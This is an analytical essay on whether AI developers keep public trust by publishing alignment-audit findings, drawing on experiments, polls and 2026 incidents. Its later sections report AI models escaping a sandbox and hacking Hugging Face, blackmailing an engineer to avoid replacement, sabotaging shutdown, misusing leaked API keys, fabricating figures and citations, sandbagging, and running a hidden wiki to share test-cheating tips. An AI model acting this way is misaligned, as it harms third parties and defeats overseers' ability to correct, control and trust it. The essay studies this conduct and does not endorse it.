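A two-company example shows how this affects the decision to disclose. As in the earlier example about exposure, trust in company A is 7 out of 10 if its flaw stays hidden, 5 if A discloses it and 3 if a newspaper does. Suppose the flaw itself lowers trust in A by 3 points, whoever reveals it, and that A gains 1 point for honesty if it speaks first and loses 1 more if the newspaper reveals the flaw first. Company B sells a similar model. The flaw lowers trust in B by half as much, but people don't credit B for A's honesty or blame it for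 A's silence.

| What happens to A's flaw | Trust in A | Trust in B |
|---|---|---|
| It stays hidden | 7 | 7 |
| A discloses it | 5 | 5.5 |
| A newspaper exposes it | 3 | 5.5 |

A is still better off disclosing if the chance of exposure is above one half. B loses 1.5 points whether A discloses the flaw or someone else exposes it, so B would prefer that A stay silent unless exposure is certain. Rivals may therefore discourage A from disclosing even when disclosure is in A's interest.

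But spillover also leaves A only half a point behind B after disclosing, instead of 2 points. If customers choose by comparing the two companies, A therefore loses less by being honest when there is spillover.

Now suppose B's model has the same flaw. Disclosing it first would have lowered trust in B from 7 to 5. After A's disclosure, people already partly hold the flaw against B, so admitting it would lower trust in B only from 5.5 to 5. If B stays silent and the chance of exposure is *p*, expected trust in B is 5.5(1 − *p*) + 3*p*, or 5.5 − 2.5*p*. That is less than 5 when *p* is above 0.2, so B now has reason to disclose once the risk of exposure passes 20%, instead of 50%. Each company would prefer the other to disclose first, but once one has, the other loses much less trust by following.

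This conclusion assumes that B gets full credit for honesty even though it spoke second, but readers might think A forced it to speak. It also assumes that the risk of exposure stays the same after A's announcement, but journalists would probably start testing B's model for the same flaw, which would give B more reason to speak. The example also counts only trust in the companies and leaves out what users gain from knowing about the flaw.

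The most doubtful assumption is that A's flaw lowers trust in B but A's cover-up doesn't lower it further. If a cover-up at A made people suspect B of hiding things too, so that B lost 2 points after an exposure instead of 1.5, B would prefer A to disclose once the risk of exposure passed 75%. If people judge each model separately, as the players in Roberts and colleagues' games seem to have done, A's disclosure doesn't lower trust in B, and B has no reason to wait for A.

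## What surveys and experiments show about AI companies

Most of the evidence so far comes from studies of politicians, health authorities, and invented airlines and drug companies. A few researchers have also run experiments on how openness affects trust in AI companies, and in 2026 pollsters repeatedly asked the public about real ones.

### Experiments on openness

In February 2024, Prissé and colleagues asked 600 people in Singapore to grade descriptions of imaginary AI companies. Each description combined five features, each in a good, middling or bad version. Everyone graded 40 descriptions, and the researchers counted the first 13 as practice. The table shows how much the good and middling versions of each feature raised a company's grade compared with the bad one.

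| Feature | Good version | Middling version |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining how its technology works | +1.82 | +0.87 |
| Considering society and customers | +1.52 | +0.69 |
| Following outside standards | +0.62 | +0.47 |
| Training data | +0.02 | +0.43 |
| Reliability | +0.14 | +0.12 |

Full explanations raised the grade about 13 times as much as high reliability did. In the good version, participants read that the company fully explains how its technology works, but nothing about errors, risks or failed tests. The experiment therefore did not test whether a company can safely admit its AI's mistakes as long as it explains itself.

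The reliability feature did not involve mistakes either. The AI in the bad version could do its job in standard conditions, and the AI in the good version could also handle a variety of complex ones. Most people need an AI only for ordinary tasks, so they had little reason to care about the difference. They might care much more about an AI that gets ordinary tasks wrong or deceives its users.

The experiment does show that people distrust companies that explain nothing. In a second task, participants chose the more trustworthy of two companies that each had one bad feature. They chose a company that explained nothing only 37% of the time, less often than a company with any other bad feature.

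Prissé and colleagues also suggest that people may suspect a company that gives a partial explanation of hiding something. Their evidence is that selective explanations added about 0.2 points less when the AI's reliability was middling. However, they report only some of the statistically significant combinations, and some of those could be due to chance. Selective explanations also earned much better grades than no explanation.

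In *The responsibility to inform*, Xu and Dong (2026) came closer to testing an admission of flaws. They invented a company called BrightPathAI and showed 270 people in the United States and 275 in China one post each from its blog, either open or vague. The open post explained what data the company used and frankly discussed the AI's known limitations. It also linked to user forums, gave a schedule of public consultations, and described an independent ethics board and a way to appeal. The vague post praised the product and promised responsible innovation, but gave no details.

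Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how ready they were to use the company's AI, including whether they understood it, felt able to use it and wanted to learn more. They also rated how well the company informed people, invited participation and accepted accountability. One accountability question was whether the company willingly shared information that might damage it.

The results imply that the open post raised people's readiness to use the company's AI by about 0.66 points in the United States and 1.42 in China. The American figure combines a 0.97-point increase, which came from the post making the company seem more open, with a 0.31-point decrease that came about in some other way. Among Americans who thought the company equally open, those who had read the open post tended to be less ready to use its AI.

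Reading about the AI's limitations may have made people think better of the company and worse of the product, as in the vaccine experiments. The data can't confirm this, because everyone who read about the limitations also read about the forums, the ethics board and the appeals. A third post with everything except the limitations would have isolated the effect of admitting them. Xu and Dong also could not randomise people's impressions of the company, so their division of the effect into two parts is less certain than their estimate of the total.

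Readiness to use an AI is also different from trust in it. Someone may feel readier to use an AI because they now know which tasks not to give it. Their trust would then be better calibrated, but not necessarily greater.

American readers of the vague post still rated the company's communication 4.54 out of 7 for transparency, above the midpoint, while readers of the open post rated it 5.86. People who see only a company's promotional text may not notice how much it leaves out. A company that says little may therefore lose less trust in practice than in Prissé and colleagues' experiment, where participants could compare dozens of companies.

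A company that discloses a flaw in its AI also has to deal with people's existing doubts about the technology. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, gave 1,491 American adults three short news items about scientific progress in language, medicine and dating. Half read about AI (GPT language models, an algorithm that detects cervical cancer, and chatbots that act as romantic partners). The others read about how babies learn language, an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer, and the brain chemistry of love.

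People trusted the AI advance less than the non-AI one in all three areas, by 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for dating. Nikolova and Angrisani write that information about AI decreased trust, but every participant read some news, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's trust fell. The news items also differed in ways other than the use of AI. A chatbot partner is a product that many people would dislike however well it worked, whereas a discovery about brain chemistry doesn't require readers to use anything.

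The gap was smallest in medicine, even though mistakes there can do the most harm. About half of that gap came from people feeling less excited about the AI advance than about the other one. Since people's doubts depend so much on what the AI is for, the same admission might reduce trust in a cancer detector and a chatbot partner by different amounts. None of the three experiments tested this, and Nikolova and Angrisani did not ask about trust in companies.

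### What people want companies to publish

The US public strongly supports disclosure in principle. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a poll of 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June 2026. In the poll, 89% supported requiring AI companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, including 55% who strongly supported it. Also, 89% supported having independent experts review these systems before release.

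These figures do not show that publishing test results would make people trust a company more. Car buyers want crash-test results so they can avoid dangerous cars, and a car that does badly loses customers. The Trusting News surveys on AI in journalism found much the same.

Many people may want test results published because they distrust the companies. When Verasight asked about the regulations AI companies have proposed for their industry, 43% said the proposals mainly benefit the companies, and only 9% said they mainly protect the public. Another 15% said they do both equally, and 33% did not know enough to judge. Since 89% of adults wanted publication to be mandatory, at least 32% must have both wanted this and thought the proposals mainly benefit the companies, which is at least 74% of those who thought so.

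The question was also about a legal requirement, whereas the experiments on self-disclosure were about voluntary confessions. If every company has to publish its results, doing so is little evidence of any one company's honesty. A law could still increase trust by making people more confident that no company is hiding bad results.

The poll did not ask people to react to an actual test result, and someone who supports publication can still be alarmed to read that a model deceived its testers. Some of the support may also be weak, because the four answers ranged from strong support to strong opposition, with no "unsure" option. When the question about the companies' motives included that option, a third of respondents chose it.

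The poll also asked whether adults trusted Anthropic or the US government more to determine whether a model was safe. The availability of such an answer matters even more here, because 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Only 14% chose Anthropic, while 30% chose the government, so Anthropic's share among those with an opinion was about a third. Someone who chose the government may also trust Anthropic a good deal, so the 86% who did not choose Anthropic do not necessarily distrust it.

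Public suspicion of AI companies' motives matters because self-disclosure seems to lose its benefit when people recognise it as an attempt to persuade them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and wrote that ordinary people "always suspect that we are cooking up some new way to screw them over", according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026).

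Amodei doubted that any public relations campaign could change this, and said that one of the few things that could was "actually curing cancer". He may be right that a visible benefit would impress people more than anything a company says about itself. But a cure would mainly show ability and perhaps benevolence, while much of the public's suspicion is about integrity. People could welcome the cure and still doubt what the company says about its own failures.

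### How people rate the companies

Opinions of AI companies are poor in Britain too. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that in October 2026, 59% of people in the UK had an unfavourable opinion of them. The figure was 64% for social media companies, 54% for energy utilities and 52% for arms manufacturers. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular than AI companies.

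Opinions varied little by gender or political party, but a great deal by how often people used AI.

| Use of AI | Unfavourable opinion of AI companies |
|---|---|
| Daily | 34% |
| Weekly | 52% |
| Less often | 55% |
| Used it in the past | 69% |
| Never used it | 76% |

TechRadar suggests that using AI probably improves people's opinion of AI companies. It is just as plausible that people's opinion affects whether they use AI, since those who dislike a company have a reason to avoid its products. Experience does not always seem to help, as 69% of former users still have an unfavourable opinion. Some may have stopped because the AI disappointed them, and others because of what they read about the companies.

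The same disclosure will reach people with very different experience of AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can compare a published flaw with hundreds of answers they have seen, while people who have never used one can judge it only from the news.

Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a press release from a public opinion consultancy, reports a poll of 1,566 registered voters in the United States. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft had an average net rating of +20 (the share of positive views minus the share of negative ones), while Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI were between −20 and −42. All eight companies work on AI, but people know the first four for shopping, phones, search and office software.

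When the pollsters asked which of the eight companies voters trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none of them or were unsure. Google came first, with 10%. A company trying to stand out by being honest about its flaws would therefore have had no widely trusted rival to overtake. But people who see little difference between the companies may not remember which one was honest.

Most young Americans in one survey distrusted the AI industry's leaders too. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* describes the survey, in which CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine prominent people in the industry to act responsibly on AI. Distrust ranged from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of the data analysis company Palantir. It was 75% for Amodei and about 70% for Sam Altman of OpenAI.

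### Who spoke first in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies had to explain several real incidents in which their models misbehaved. These cases look like a natural test of self-disclosure, because the companies learned of the problems and revealed them in different ways.

The best known case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that OpenAI models undergoing internal tests broke out of an environment that was supposed to be offline, reached the internet, and used a previously unknown exploit to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI's employees had not directed the attack and did not know about it for several days.

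According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026), Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The victim therefore disclosed the attack before OpenAI did. But OpenAI itself had to identify its models as the attackers, which was the more damaging fact for the company.

Who "spoke first" therefore depends on whether people care more about the attack or the attacker. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report from September, describes OpenAI as "revealing" that its agents had escaped and hacked another company. Someone who read only that article could easily think OpenAI had spoken first. Many students in the Brian Wallace experiment were also unsure who had spoken first.

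Anthropic itself disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. This is closer to the self-disclosure in the experiments, but OpenAI's incident was already in the news. Some readers may have given Anthropic credit for volunteering the information, while others may have assumed that it expected to be found out, or wondered why it hadn't disclosed the events from April sooner.

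The two cases also differ in the number of victims, how well known the companies were and what people already thought of them. So even perfect measurements of trust in both companies could not show how much of the difference in trust came from who disclosed the problem first.

### Looking for a change in trust

Measuring the effect of one of these disclosures would require at least figures for the same company from before and after it. The Veleonis poll, conducted from 2 to 4 May, before the incidents, gave Amodei a net rating of −33 and Altman −51. In the survey of young Americans published in August, Amodei was slightly more distrusted than Altman. A reader comparing the two polls might conclude that Anthropic's disclosure had damaged Amodei more than the hack had damaged Altman.

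The two polls don't support that conclusion. The first covered registered voters of all ages and asked for a general opinion, while the second covered people under 35 and asked about responsible conduct. A net rating also depends on how many people have heard of someone. If 20% like an executive, 53% dislike him and the rest don't know him, his rating is −33, even though about 73% of those with an opinion dislike him. TechRadar doesn't give the second poll's interview dates, so some or all of the interviews could have taken place before the disclosures.

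In the same survey, Sundar Pichai, head of Google's parent company, was as distrusted as Amodei, and Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, which is best known for chips, was about as distrusted as Altman. Distrust seems to apply to the whole group, so it would be hard to find the effect of one company's announcement in these figures.

Combining polls can even make a trend appear reversed. In the May poll, 68% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that Pew Research Center found later that summer that more than half of Americans felt this way about AI in daily life. If the Pew figure was below 68%, combining the polls would suggest that concern fell after the hack.

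Pew's earlier results show the opposite over a longer period, since the figure was 37% in 2021. Tangermann (2026) writes in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly* that scepticism about AI crossed a symbolic threshold for the first time. But a comparison between 2021 and 2026 covers the whole period since the launch of ChatGPT, so it can't isolate the effect of the events of one July.

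Reuters and Ipsos asked the same question repeatedly, which avoids some of these problems. The Straits Times reported that 39% of Americans in the September poll thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. This was the highest figure since Reuters and Ipsos first asked the question in March. The poll surveyed 1,277 adults and had a margin of error of 3 percentage points.

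The rise from 36% to 39% is the same size as the margin of error for a single poll. The margin of error for a change between two polls is larger, because both contain sampling error. If the August poll was equally precise, that margin is about 4.2 points (3 multiplied by the square root of 2), so the true figure could have stayed the same or even fallen slightly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size, the pollsters would need about 4,100 people in each poll.

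Even a definite rise would not show the effect of the hack, because both polls took place after it. The question also doesn't measure trust in a company. Another question in the same poll came closer to measuring this, and 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. However, there is no earlier figure to compare this with.

Between the two polls, an Anthropic researcher also publicly resigned over the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, and major companies called for slower development. In the September poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news about those calls. The calls were also a kind of disclosure, since the companies were admitting that their own technology may be dangerous. The poll therefore can't separate people's reactions to the calls from their reactions to the incidents.

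Many people's objections to AI have little to do with misbehaving models. In the survey of young Americans, 45% expected AI to harm their careers and 60% wanted data centre construction to slow down. Voters in the Veleonis poll mentioned job losses, misinformation, and the electricity and water that data centres use. If electricity bills rose in the month that OpenAI published a safety report, trust in the company could fall regardless of what the report contained.

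OpenAI was also losing trust in Australia before the hack. *Australians may love genAI, but we don't trust it*, an article from ACS, Australia's professional association for computing, describes a quarterly ranking by the pollster Roy Morgan. In a survey of 17,310 people, OpenAI fell seven places to become the country's 19th most distrusted brand. According to the article, the company had just been through a court battle with Elon Musk, who had publicly questioned its integrity. If OpenAI fell further in the next ranking, the hack might be the reason, but the decline might also have continued anyway.

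Roy Morgan's ranking is still closer to the evidence needed, because it names the company and repeats the same survey every quarter. YouGov's question to Americans on 13 November, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), is less suitable because it covers the leaders of all the major companies together. If one company gained trust by disclosing a flaw and another lost trust by hiding one, the answers might not change.

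Pollsters could remove some of the influence of other news by comparing a company that made a disclosure with one that did not. Suppose OpenAI's net rating fell by 8 points over a summer and a rival's fell by 5. General news about AI might explain 5 points of OpenAI's fall, leaving 3 for its own incident and how it handled it. But if OpenAI's incident also lowered trust in the rival, as the spillover experiments suggest it could, some of the 5 points attributed to general news would be due to the incident, and the comparison would understate the damage.

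## What the evidence implies for publishing alignment audits

No experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read or not read the results of an alignment audit, and the polls can't isolate the effect of one company's announcement. Predicting how publishing an audit affects trust therefore means starting from experiments on politicians, doctors and faulty products, then considering how an audit finding differs from the flaws they tested. A disclosure Anthropic made in May 2025 is a useful case to compare with those experiments.

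### The blackmail test of May 2025

Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. In one test described there, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company, with access to emails implying that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails said that the new AI shared its values, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of test runs.

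Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic found that such extreme actions were rare and hard to provoke in the finished model, though more common than in earlier models. It concluded that its findings did not amount to a major new risk.

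*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes a backlash on social media, where some people said the results made users distrust both the model and Anthropic. Much of the anger was about another finding, that the model might report users to the authorities if it detected wrongdoing. But people who post complaints are not a representative sample. The blogger and developer Willison quoted the blackmail passage too, and called the card "so much fun".

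### How an audit finding differs from the flaws in the experiments

The model in Anthropic's test had no real victim. In Freel and colleagues' image experiment, people lost less trust after a mild error than after a severe one, so misconduct in a test should reduce trust in a developer less than the same misconduct in use, but only if readers understand the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls findings from staged tests "easy to misread". A reader might take 84% as the model's rate of blackmail in ordinary work. If, hypothetically, one office task in a million put the model in such a situation, it would attempt blackmail in fewer than one task in a million. Nobody knows how often such situations arise, so readers can't use the 84% to calibrate their trust.

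Misconduct in a test can also cause harm. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents involving unreleased models or training runs. In one, a model looking for earnings figures searched public code for leaked API keys (codes that give a program access to a service) and used one it found. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up. Readers have less reason to discount a test result if the model accessed other people's systems during the test.

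Audit findings also suggest bad intent more than poor skill. In another of OpenAI's incidents, an agent correctly listed lakes above a certain size but couldn't give the web citation the task required. It faked one by uploading its answer to the internet and citing that, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*.

This probably makes the loss of trust in the model larger and harder to repair. In the experiment on hazards, explaining a deliberate choice did not repair people's views of a partner's integrity or benevolence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports a more closely related experiment, on an interface that exposes a language model's manipulative tactics. People rated the model's advice before and after a debriefing.

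| Group | Accuracy rating before debriefing | Accuracy rating after | Intention to rely on the advice, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the interface (250 people) | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.63 |
| With the interface (238 people) | 3.76 | 3.15 | 2.81 |

Ratings fell after the debriefing in both groups, and people who had used the interface ended up trusting the advice less than the other group did. Their distrust was reasonable because they had received the advice themselves, while someone who reads about a staged test has less reason for distrust. The experiment had no group that learned of honest mistakes, so it can't show how much of the fall came from the apparent intent.

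How apparent intent affects trust in the developer is less clear. Hegner and colleagues found that a company gained from being the first to disclose a moral failing but not a product failing. However, the company in their study had itself misbehaved, whereas an AI developer reports misbehaviour by a system it made.

Outsiders might never have discovered some audit findings. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that outside evaluators mostly test models to which the company has already added safeguards. A company probably gets more credit for publishing findings that outsiders were unlikely to discover, because Krylova and colleagues found that a confession was more credible when exposure had been unlikely. But a company that keeps such findings to itself is also less likely to be caught.

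Readers can only credit a developer for disclosing flaws if they believe it had a choice. OpenAI published its six incidents 11 days after confirming another that Reuters had exposed, so some readers may have assumed it was trying to pre-empt further reports.

A frightening result can also benefit a developer, by making its model sound powerful and the company sound careful for catching the scheming. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) opens with a sentence that mentions both the model's coding skills and its ability to scheme. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic described another model, Fable 5, as more capable than any it had made generally available, and said that better guardrails made the company comfortable with the release.

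Readers who see an audit as advertising will probably give the company less credit for honesty. The evidence for this is moderately good, since self-disclosure stopped helping the discloser in both Lee's experiment and Dolnik and colleagues' mock trial once people recognised it as persuasion. No study has tested whether people see audit results this way. Researchers could test this by telling some readers that a finding came from the developer and others that it came from an independent auditor.

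Most people learn of an audit from the press, which may leave out the test's conditions or the fact that the company volunteered the result. The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* includes the 84% figure but not the fact that the test restricted the model's choices. VentureBeat called the model's tendency to report users a "feature", then corrected the article because Anthropic had not designed it intentionally. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reports on OpenAI's six incidents and uses the most dramatic line as its headline.

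Press coverage doesn't necessarily remove the benefit of disclosing a flaw first. The students in Fennis and Stroebe's study read about AescuMed in a newspaper article, and disclosing first still helped the company. But the researchers wrote that article, and a real journalist might have mentioned the company's role in the disclosure only in passing.

A developer also can't avoid press coverage by putting a finding deep in a long document. Fortune (2026) reports that within hours of Fable 5's release, critics were attacking a paragraph in its 319-page system card, where Anthropic had disclosed that the model would quietly give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. People had more reason to blame Anthropic for this than for a test result, because it was the company's own policy. Even so, the case suggests that a disclosure few people are likely to read may earn little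 credit for openness.

### When publishing preserves more trust than silence

These differences push trust in both directions, so a developer can't simply apply an average from earlier experiments. It can, however, turn the earlier example about exposure into a general break-even rule. As far as trust goes, it should publish if

trust after self-disclosure > *p* × trust after exposure + (1 − *p*) × trust under lasting silence,

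where *p* is the chance that someone else exposes the finding. If exposure would lower trust, this is the same as publishing when *p* is greater than

(trust under silence − trust after self-disclosure) ÷ (trust under silence − trust after exposure).

The top line is the trust lost by confessing and the bottom line is the trust lost by being exposed.

As in that example, suppose trust is 7 out of 10 if the flaws stay hidden and 3 if they are exposed. Staying silent then gives an expected trust of 6.6 with a 10% chance of exposure and 4.2 with a 70% chance. All the numbers in the table are invented.

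| How people receive the published finding | Trust after publishing | Better for trust if *p* is 10% | Better for trust if *p* is 70% | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They understand the test and credit the developer's honesty | 6 | Silence | Publishing | 25% |
| They understand the test but give little credit | 5 | Silence | Publishing | 50% |
| They see only an alarming headline | 4 | Silence | Silence, narrowly | 75% |

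Publishing an audit's finding is usually better for trust than silence if the finding is likely to be exposed anyway, unless the coverage is so bad that it does almost as much damage as exposure would. If exposure is unlikely, silence is better for trust, even if people would receive the finding well.

Most self-disclosure experiments can't provide real numbers for the rule because every group heard the bad news. For example, students rated Brian Wallace's trustworthiness 3.76 out of 9 after exposure, 4.75 after a bare confession and 5.63 when he gave his reason for confessing. If students who had read nothing about the donation would have rated him 7, which is a guess, the break-even chance of exposure would be 69% for the bare confession and 42% for the one with a reason. Publication could therefore be worthwhile at a much lower risk of exposure if the developer explains why it is publishing.

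The risk that someone else will reveal a flaw depends on the flaw. Outsiders are least likely to discover how an early version of a model behaved inside the company, but an employee could still reveal it. Outsiders can test a released model themselves. For example, Goldman describes how Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, found that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

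Misconduct on the open internet is even harder to hide. In 2026, OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a little-used German wiki as a message board, where they shared tips for cheating on tests. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI officials had known for weeks, according to the Reuters account in The Straits Times, *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

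Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says the agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI explained that it had considered the incident similar to others it had already shared. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) was angry about the silence and warned the company to reveal anything else it was hiding. This is one commentator's reaction, and nobody appears to have measured how the exposure affected trust in OpenAI.

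His reaction does point to a problem with applying the rule to one finding at a time. If a developer hides five findings, each with an independent 20% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 67%. If a single exposure makes people suspect that the developer hides things in general, 67% is a more relevant risk than 20%. But publishing five findings may also reduce trust more than publishing one.

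### The case for publishing and the case against

Goldman argues that hiding problems found in testing will breed mistrust, slow adoption and hinder efforts to reduce risks. The self-disclosure experiments support the claim about mistrust only if the hidden problems are later revealed. Publication also has a more direct benefit, which is to give users information they can act on. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic advises caution about telling a model to "take initiative" in ethically doubtful situations, because a model with the necessary access might act on misleading information and lock users out of systems or email journalists and the police. A business can follow that advice without forming a general opinion of AI.

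A developer can also publish results in a form that is harder to misread. Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report test results from both before and after mitigation, meaning safety training, filters and other safeguards. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on chemistry questions chosen to reveal dangerous knowledge. But when the researchers made 39 dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half, and o1 with only 10% to 15%. A reader who saw only the knowledge scores would think the models equally risky, but with only the compliance rates might overlook what o1 could reveal if a user got past its safeguards.

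They acknowledge that their proposal addresses misuse by people, not misalignment. Claude Opus 4 shows why the same comparison would still help with alignment audits. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, to examine an early version of the model. Apollo found such high rates of scheming and deception that it advised against deploying that version, even inside the company. Anthropic attributed most of this behaviour to the early version being too willing to follow harmful instructions. It says it then largely fixed that problem, partly by restoring training data it had accidentally omitted.

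Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, although it believed from similar tests that the model now behaved much like others already in use. Readers therefore had an outside result from before the fix, but only the company's judgement of how the fixed model would do on the same tests. PC Gamer's headline also includes Apollo's finding without saying that it concerned an early version.

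Publishing results from the same test before and after a fix would probably preserve more trust than publishing the flaw alone, because in Pareek and colleagues' experiment, announcing an update repaired trust most effectively. That trust would also be better founded, provided the model hadn't merely learned to recognise the test.

One argument against publication is that the May 2025 headlines may have made people distrust answers unrelated to the finding. Goldman, who favours openness, worries about people wondering with every prompt whether a chatbot is plotting against them. Such general suspicion may lead people to reject useful advice without avoiding much harm.

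A developer could instead report its findings in confidence. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies should give full results to government safety institutes when publishing them would be a security risk, and that the institutes should then publish summaries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out the choices in designing a reporting system, including who receives the reports, whether reporting is compulsory and whether an event must have caused harm to count. Confidential reporting could inform regulators without producing alarming headlines, but independent researchers could not check the evidence.

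Confidential reporting also doesn't remove the risk of exposure. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki incident, but would not say when it arrived. Alex Bores, a New York state politician, then asked whether OpenAI had answered the EU while stonewalling Congress.

### Whether trust is the right goal

Goldman quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that "the people who need information on the model are people like me". He means the minority who follow AI closely to prevent serious harm to society. Publishing an audit can be worthwhile even if people trust the developer less, if it helps researchers find a remedy or regulators stop a dangerous release. Some of that loss of trust is an improvement if people had trusted the model too much.

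A developer that cared only about trust might also avoid looking for flaws. In the middle row of the table, trust after publishing is 5. If people are more forgiving when the developer never knew about a flaw, trust might fall to 5 instead of 3 after an outsider finds it. With a 50% chance of exposure, skipping the audit gives an expected trust of 6, while carrying it out gives 5 whether the developer publishes the result or hides it. These numbers are invented too, and people might be just as angry with a company that had not looked. But if they are roughly right, developers that decide based on trust alone have a reason not to audit.

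The reply is that trust still matters because developers respond to it. If Anthropic suffers a backlash for publishing, other companies may test or publish less, and researchers and regulators could end up with less information overall. Goldman thinks this is likely. She notes that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and that Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. Both events took place in March and April 2025, before the backlash, so they can't be effects of it and show only that some companies were already reluctant to publish.

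Later events don't settle the matter. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment and said it had been publishing such disclosures less often than it would like. It had already been through the Hugging Face attack and the exposure of the wiki incident by then, so it may have feared another exposure more than a backlash. Anthropic has also continued to publish alignment findings.

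A legal duty to disclose would reduce the deterrent, because no company could gain an advantage by staying silent. Nolan reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe, but those reports go to the EU's AI Office, not the public. It is also unclear how far such rules apply to misconduct in training and testing. Nolan writes that the Act may have required a report on the wiki incident, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, finds that the deadlines in the EU code that OpenAI signed do not cover that kind of event. So a developer that publishes a bad audit result while its rivals keep theirs private still does so largely at its own risk.
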